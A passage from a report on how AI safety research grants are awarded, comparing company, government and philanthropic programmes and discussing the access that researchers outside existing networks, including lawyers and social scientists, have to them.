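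AI companies fund some of the other grants. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million, together with philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a second group of 11 grantees, who shared over $5 million. More than 100 had applied, so at most about one in nine succeeded. Four of the 11 were universities: the California Institute of Technology, the universities of Illinois and Toronto, and Morgan State, a historically Black university in Baltimore that seldom appears on lists of AI safety grants. The others included Apollo Research and FAR.AI, which the community funders know well.

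The forum, the four companies' own industry body, calls the review rigorous but does not say who did it or what overhead the fund allows. It took over the fund after the original manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems, so a professor with a broad idea will probably need to look elsewhere.

OpenAI announced a $10 million fast grants programme in December 2023, with help from Eric Schmidt. It was open to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals, including those without experience in alignment. OpenAI chose the winners itself. It aimed to pay within a month of preliminary approval, faster than Open Philanthropy usually paid universities, and was willing to negotiate the grant agreement. The team behind the programme broke up in May 2024, and OpenAI does not appear to have run another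 round.

Some large foundations with no roots in effective altruism have also begun to make individual grants. In October 2026, the University of Virginia announced $3.4 million from the Hewlett Foundation (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*). Stephen Turner and his colleagues will use the money to examine whether AI models' scores on biology benchmarks match what the models can do in a laboratory, a study that Coefficient Giving could easily have funded.

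### The Alignment Project

The largest of these programmes, the Alignment Project, combines public, philanthropic and company money. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared that with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. By February 2026 the total was £27 million. OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other listed backers included Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences, several smaller philanthropic funds, and Canadian and Australian public bodies, but not Coefficient.

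The call invited both experts and people "just beginning to explore" alignment, and the winners suggest that newcomers could get funding. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, which designers can make forget things as well as remember them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method that follows a known probability distribution, so that researchers can better predict what kind of model it will produce.

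Selection had two stages, and only the second involved peer review in the ordinary sense. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the institute's researchers judged the first-stage applications. An independent panel then assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. Researchers who had helped applicants improve their proposals could not sit on the panel, so that they would not argue for their own favourites.

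About 700 of the roughly 800 applications failed at the first stage, where only staff of one institute read them, and never reached the independent panel. The staff planned to give results by 17 September 2025, a week after the deadline. Spending 15 minutes on each application would take 200 hours, a full working week for five people, though staff could have read the early ones sooner. This stage could easily have eliminated applicants the panel would have liked, and rejected applicants got no individual feedback.

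The terms were awkward for universities. The institute recommended projects of four to six months, too short for a new PhD student and barely long enough to hire a postdoc. It paid monthly in arrears, so a university had to spend its own money first. Universities could not negotiate the agreement, which would end if the professor moved. Its overhead allowance was more generous than Coefficient's. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* let a university claim 20% of labour costs with no further paperwork, or calculate its own figure for the institute to check.

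When the government announced the winners, it promised another round for the summer of 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page later withdrew that promise, saying a similar programme was unlikely this year, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports an earlier round of smaller grants, with 20 awards of up to £200,000, from over 300 applications, for protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI risks.

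| Programme | Money | Who chooses | Overhead | Universities among the winners | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned | NSF, on the advice of outside experts | Negotiated federal rate | All 11 first-round projects | Archived |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in 2025 | Staff and external reviewers, in the 2026 call | 10% at most | Many, but no total given | 2026 call closed |
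| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Not explained | No published rule | 4 of 11 in the second group | Remainder for narrow projects |
| OpenAI fast grants | $10 million | OpenAI | 10% of direct costs | No total given | Closed |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | UK AISI staff, then an independent panel and a board | 20% of labour, or a calculated figure | Many, but no total given | Closed |

The programmes are less independent than they appear in the table. Schmidt Sciences and OpenAI each fund their own programme as well as the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. But the programmes use different reviewers, so rejection by one does not necessarily predict rejection by another.

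### Whether open review widens access

Fifteen universities shared NSF's 11 first-round projects. Only three of them, Berkeley, Princeton and Illinois, are also among the ten universities in the earlier count of Coefficient's grants. Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, which did well in that count, are not on NSF's list. Berkeley, which received just over half of the Coefficient money in that count, was a partner in two NSF projects but was not the first-named university in either. Nebraska, South Carolina and Augusta were also among the fifteen, and none of them is known as a centre of effective altruism.

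The comparison is rough because the count of Coefficient's grants was incomplete, British and Canadian universities could not apply to NSF, and professors at Stanford may have chosen not to apply. Success rates are also unknown, since NSF did not say how many proposals it had received. Still, the two lists differ enough to suggest that the money reached people whom Open Philanthropy's staff would not have found.

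Those people had networks of their own. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reports that two of the 11 awards went to teams with members from a single robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Naira Hovakimyan of Illinois leads another of the projects, and her partner at South Carolina is a former postdoc of hers, according to Tucker, writing for her university. Researchers usually work with people they have trained, so this is not improper, but it shows how a smaller university can join a winning team through someone at a larger one. Academic reviewers also favour work close to their own, at least modestly, if NSF panels resemble the medical ones that Danielle Li studied.

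An outside applicant might notice that some names also recur across the philanthropic programmes. Narayanan and Daniel Kang of Illinois have each won money from both Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences* (Adams, 2025) describes the awards to Kang and his Illinois colleague. Bengio won a Schmidt award, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, won one from the Alignment Project, which he also advises. UK AISI lists seven advisers to the project, five of them professors. One of the others runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient funds heavily. The advisers guide the programme's direction, but there is no sign that they picked the winners.

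Open review replaces one network with another, but that can help an outside researcher. Hallam knows nobody at Coefficient, yet the formal methods researchers NSF would have asked to review her proposal have probably read her papers on monitors. A young lecturer who has just moved into AI from another subject would be unknown in both networks. An independent researcher with many friends in effective altruism but no university post could not have applied to NSF at all, because its rules excluded individuals.

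Rejected applicants also fare better under open review. If NSF had turned Hallam down, she would have received several pages of criticism from people who had read her whole proposal. That would have given her a fair idea of whether to change the experiment, explain it differently, or apply to another funder.

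## Researchers in law, social science and philosophy

Suppose Nora Whitlock, a professor of tort law at a public university in Kansas, wants to study whether courts could make AI developers pay for a catastrophe. She is as worried about advanced AI as Ruth Hallam and equally unknown to community funders, but fewer funding calls mention her field. The 2025 technical call included no legal or social research, and it discouraged conceptual work on AI risk, the area closest to philosophy.

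Whitlock's results are also harder for a technical grantmaker to judge. Suppose a $200 million precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. On average, it would save society 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so it is well worth buying. But a developer with $50 billion of assets can't pay more than that in damages, so the precaution would save the developer only 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million. Even strict liability therefore gives the developer too little reason to buy it. Whitlock wants to know whether compulsory insurance, or punitive damages for near misses, could close this gap under existing state law.

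A computer scientist can check that arithmetic in a minute. It is harder to judge whether a court would award punitive damages for a disaster that never happened, and the answer depends on cases the grantmaker has probably not read. Other researchers can run Hallam's monitors and see whether they work, but two good tort lawyers may disagree about Whitlock's article, and it may be 20 years before a court takes up the question. Coefficient Giving has had some staff who know this kind of work. Its staff profile *Julian Hazell* lists legal research among the areas in which Hazell led grant investigations, and his degree is in social science. But he left in early 2026, and a funder with few such staff has to rely more on outside advisers, whom Whitlock doesn't know.

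A scholarly book often takes five years or more, while most community grants last one or two. She could propose a single article or a model statute for the grant and write the book later, but then the grant would pay for only part of the work her department will judge her on.

### The AI governance call

From 2024 until January 2026, Whitlock could have answered a call that named her field. Open Philanthropy invited expressions of interest in six areas:

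- technical AI governance, such as tracking computing power or testing models
- government policy proposals, worked out in enough detail to debate
- policies for the leading AI companies, such as incident reporting and outside audits
- international governance
- law, including liability, antitrust and the drafting of AI rules
- strategic analysis, for example of threat models and of how soon transformative AI might arrive

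Anyone in any country could apply. Open Philanthropy suggested spending no more than an hour on the first form and aimed to answer within three weeks. A full proposal would take another two to six hours, and applicants would then wait up to three weeks to learn whether staff would investigate further.

The terms suited academics fairly well. The money could pay for legal analysis or traditional academic work, including histories of how people managed earlier dangerous technologies and papers arguing that a proposed policy was unwise. For a research project, Open Philanthropy wanted a leader with a record of high-quality research, not necessarily about AI. It also preferred people working with an established institution, which gave Whitlock an advantage over an independent researcher with many friends in effective altruism.

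At the first stage, staff looked mainly at theory of change, track record and strategic judgement, and considered the project's risks, cost and scale more fully later. Whitlock might explain her theory of change by naming the state legislators drafting an insurance requirement and the clause that depends on her answer. She would find it harder to show strategic judgement. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to "demonstrate reasoning transparency" and be "scope sensitive", which roughly means explaining how sure they are and why, and giving more weight to problems that affect more people. Effective altruists use both terms often. Law articles tend to argue for one position as strongly as possible, so a grantmaker used to seeing confidence expressed in percentages might find Whitlock overconfident.

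Open Philanthropy acknowledged that familiarity with its general perspective would probably improve an applicant's odds, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff. It suggested some reading, so Whitlock could have prepared without knowing anyone there.

Grant size was a more awkward problem. Open Philanthropy usually preferred to start new grantees at $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. If Whitlock bought out two courses at $17,500 each and paid a research assistant $25,000, she would need $60,000 a year. Adding a postdoc at $80,000 would bring the total to $140,000. Open Philanthropy wanted projects below $200,000 a year to go to other funders, though it would consider them if those funders had said no. Whitlock would therefore have to propose a larger programme or be rejected elsewhere first.

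By October 2024, Open Philanthropy had received more applications than its staff could handle. It kept the call open but warned that it would now reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. It gave no feedback on most expressions of interest, so an applicant rejected after that date could not tell whether the reason was a weak idea or a lack of staff time.

### After the call closed

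The call closed on 25 January 2026 and had apparently not reopened by early December. Coefficient Giving expects to run more governance calls but has not decided when. Hazell wrote that the pause was partly meant to free staff for active grantmaking. Another call of interest to social scientists, on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, closed two weeks after the governance call. Coefficient then began winding down its forecasting fund and expected to fund fewer of the submitted proposals than it had announced.

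While the governance call was open, Whitlock could have spent an hour filling in a form and had her idea read by Coefficient, the largest funder in the field. If staff liked it and she agreed, they could also have recommended it to more than 20 other donors. Now that the call has closed, she can't get either by filling in a form. An unsolicited email to Coefficient rarely leads to a grant, so her best hope there may be that a staff member comes across her work.

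A researcher's chances depend on where grantmakers look. *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, a critical forum post, describes active grantmaking as thinking of a project and then searching one's own network for people to run it. Coefficient's account is more encouraging, with a footnote to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* crediting much of the success so far to people found outside the staff's immediate networks. The staff have seen the grants, and the critic may not have. But the staff gave no names or numbers, and the people they found could still be friends of friends.

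The people in the footnote had built large new organisations, which is also a different job from the one Whitlock wants. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of Coefficient's governance team listed gaps that new founders could fill, including policy work in neglected countries, ways for companies and countries to de-escalate conflicts, and technology for verifying AI treaties. A political scientist who has spent ten years on arms control might lead a treaty project very well. Staff could find her by reading her papers, but they would still have to persuade her to run an organisation.

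Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's open call for founders, has the same drawback. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the backgrounds Coefficient finds most exciting, such as strong technical ability, machine learning research, auditing, and experience founding organisations. It does not list law or social science, although a lawyer might qualify through "exceptional communication skills". The smallest grants are $200,000 to $2 million for 9–18 months of planning. Founders should expect to spend considerable time on the work for years, which few professors can do without leaving their posts.

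The closest substitute for the governance call this year was Astralis Foundation's call on the role that countries other than the United States and China could play. Hazell helped draft it. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Final decisions were due within eight weeks of applying, so people who applied near the October deadline may still be waiting. The call could have suited a scholar of Canadian or South Korean AI law, but Whitlock's study of American state courts would have been a poor fit.

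### The global health call

Coefficient made a more open offer to newcomers in June. In *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, Mousa (2026) invited proposals from people who had never worked on the future of AI. She said she was more interested in getting people to work on the problem than in funding research projects specified in advance.

The call was about how poor countries in particular could prepare for an economy and a medical system transformed by AI. AI might, for instance, speed up drug design but not clinical trials or regulatory approval. It might also take over the outsourced office work that has helped some countries grow richer. Mousa's examples included a quarterly tracker of AI's effect on outsourcing jobs, and a group working on patents and access to drugs discovered by AI. Economists, health lawyers and political scientists could all have applied.

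Grants came in three sizes: under $100,000, $100,000 to $1 million, and $1 million to $10 million. The smallest covered research, writing and short policy papers, so a professor with a small project did not have to expand it to meet a minimum grant size. If the average award were $500,000, the $10–30 million budget would pay for 20 to 60 projects. Grants would usually last two years.

Mousa was unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact. One acceptable path was to inform a specific decision by a particular person or body, where a wrong decision would do real harm. A commenter asked how much of the case for an applicant's credibility had to fit within the form's 2,000-character limit, which is roughly equal to the technical call's 300 words. An unknown economist has to use some of that space to establish credibility, which a famous one can do in a line.

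In a notice titled *Co-Efficient Giving*, the University at Albany asked faculty for documents by 14 August, a week before the funder's deadline. Coefficient does not appear to have published a list of winners, so nobody can yet check whether the welcome to newcomers led to grants for them.

### Courses, training and fellowships

Open Philanthropy once ran a programme that suited philosophers without a research team very well. It paid academics to develop new university courses on topics including AI alignment, the long-run effects of AI, effective altruism and longtermism. Applicants sent a one-page outline, a short reading list, a budget and a CV. Mid-career academics could expect about $30,000–50,000 for summer salary or release from teaching, and the grant could also pay for graduate assistants and guest speakers. The funder hoped grantees would teach the course at least three times but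 did not require it. Coefficient Giving now says the programme is closed for the foreseeable future.

It lists 17 past grants, some of them shared and many of them to philosophers. Judging by titles and short descriptions, eight were for courses on effective altruism, longtermism or existential risk and five were for courses on AI. Only one title, Federico Faroldi's "Law, Ethics, and AI", mentions law. The sums were modest:

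| Recipient | University | Course | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Levinstein | Illinois | AI alignment, computer science and philosophy | $58,141 |
| Jake Nebel | Southern California | Longtermism | $33,000 |
| Jared Moore | Washington | Philosophy of AI | $15,524 |

Open Philanthropy classified Levinstein's grant as community building around global catastrophic risks, so the money was meant more to draw students' attention to these risks than to support his research. But the funder welcomed critical courses, and a small grant of this kind gave a professor a funding history with it.

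Coefficient Giving's capacity-building programme has stayed open longer. It covers fields including AI governance and the economics of AI, but its money is not mainly for direct research. Whitlock, who had found no money to study AI liability, could ask it to fund a summer school on the subject for young law lecturers.

Fellowships bring in people who are earlier in their careers or free to move. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety brought a group of philosophers to San Francisco for seven months to work on AI risk. Two of them, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, have since co-written several papers on the subject. PIBBSS, a research programme whose name refers to intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, has matched researchers from other disciplines with AI safety mentors for a summer. Hazell was a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI),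 a policy research organisation, before he became a grantmaker. He had also worked for Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organisation, so his career is poor evidence of what a fellowship does for someone outside the effective altruist network.

A doctoral student in political science who studies how AI agents bargain might qualify for the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship. The fellowship includes a budget for computing and conferences, but invitations to the foundation's events may help her more, since some of these are private or meant for senior researchers. She could meet people there who would later vouch for her work.

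Funders outside the effective altruist community also pay for work on AI and society, usually for different reasons. Humanity AI, a group of ten philanthropies, offers $10 million through its *Open Call for Proposals* for American projects on education, labour, and the humanities and arts. Workers, students, artists or other affected people must lead the projects, so a professor would probably need to join as a partner.

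### Whether recipients already had ties

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia. Open Philanthropy's page about course grants lists his course on growth and labour among those it had not funded but would have liked to. His free online course on the economics of AI received community funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, according to GovAI's *'Economics of AI' Open Online Course*. Korinek led GovAI's work on economics when the course came out, so he had an institutional tie by then. Future of Life Institute's *University of Virginia* (2025) lists a further $109,564 for his research on transformative AI.

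He was also an established economist studying a question few others had taken up, and might well have won both grants without GovAI. The public record does not show whether he joined GovAI before or after the Long-Term Future Fund made its decision.

Levinstein's tie was more academic. In 2020 he published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom a grantmaker could have asked about him. There is no comparable evidence for Nebel. Open Philanthropy's *University of Southern California course development support* explains that the funder had sought applications, but doesn't mention whether staff knew him. Open Philanthropy disclosed that five of the instructors on its unfunded list, including Stuart Russell and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, led groups it supported. It published no similar note about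 the people it paid.

In philosophy, a researcher's topic is particularly hard to separate from their ties to effective altruism. Effective altruists did much to develop longtermism, so a philosopher who teaches it has probably read their work and may have met several of them. They had no similar role in developing tort law, so an expert on liability could work on exactly the topic a funder wants to support without ever having come across the movement.

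### Rejections for topic and for lack of ties

Researchers can often tell from a call's published rules whether a proposal was rejected because of its topic. Here is how four projects would probably have fared under the two Coefficient calls.

| Project | AI governance call | Global health call |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' liability for an AI catastrophe | Eligible | Excluded, since it is mainly about catastrophic risk |
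| AI's effect on outsourced office jobs in the Philippines | Ineligible without a link to catastrophic risk | Eligible |
| Racial bias in today's hiring software | Ineligible | Poor fit, since it concerns present systems |
| Whether AI systems can own copyright | Ineligible | Poor fit |

A scholar with the third or fourth project would have needed a different funder even if she knew many grantmakers. Many academics who study AI and society work on questions like these, so the grantees would probably include few of them even if staff ignored ties altogether.

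Whitlock's project is on an eligible topic. If Open Philanthropy had rejected it, the reason might have been a weak plan, her small budget, a shortage of staff time or the lack of anyone to vouch for her. Without feedback, she could not have known which, and she could not have found out from public grant lists.

Coefficient's own files might show whether raising the bar affects unknown applicants more than known ones. Coefficient raised its bar in October 2024 and kept the same six subject areas. In the earlier model of known and unknown applicants, raising the bar from 1.0 to 1.5 cuts the share of known applicants who pass from 13% to 5%, and the share of unknown applicants who pass from 8% to 2%, which is a proportionally larger drop. If the same thing happened at Coefficient, and the mix of people applying did not change much, unknown applicants should have made up a smaller share of those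 whom staff invited to go further after October. Someone with access to the files could check this by comparing the months before and after the change.
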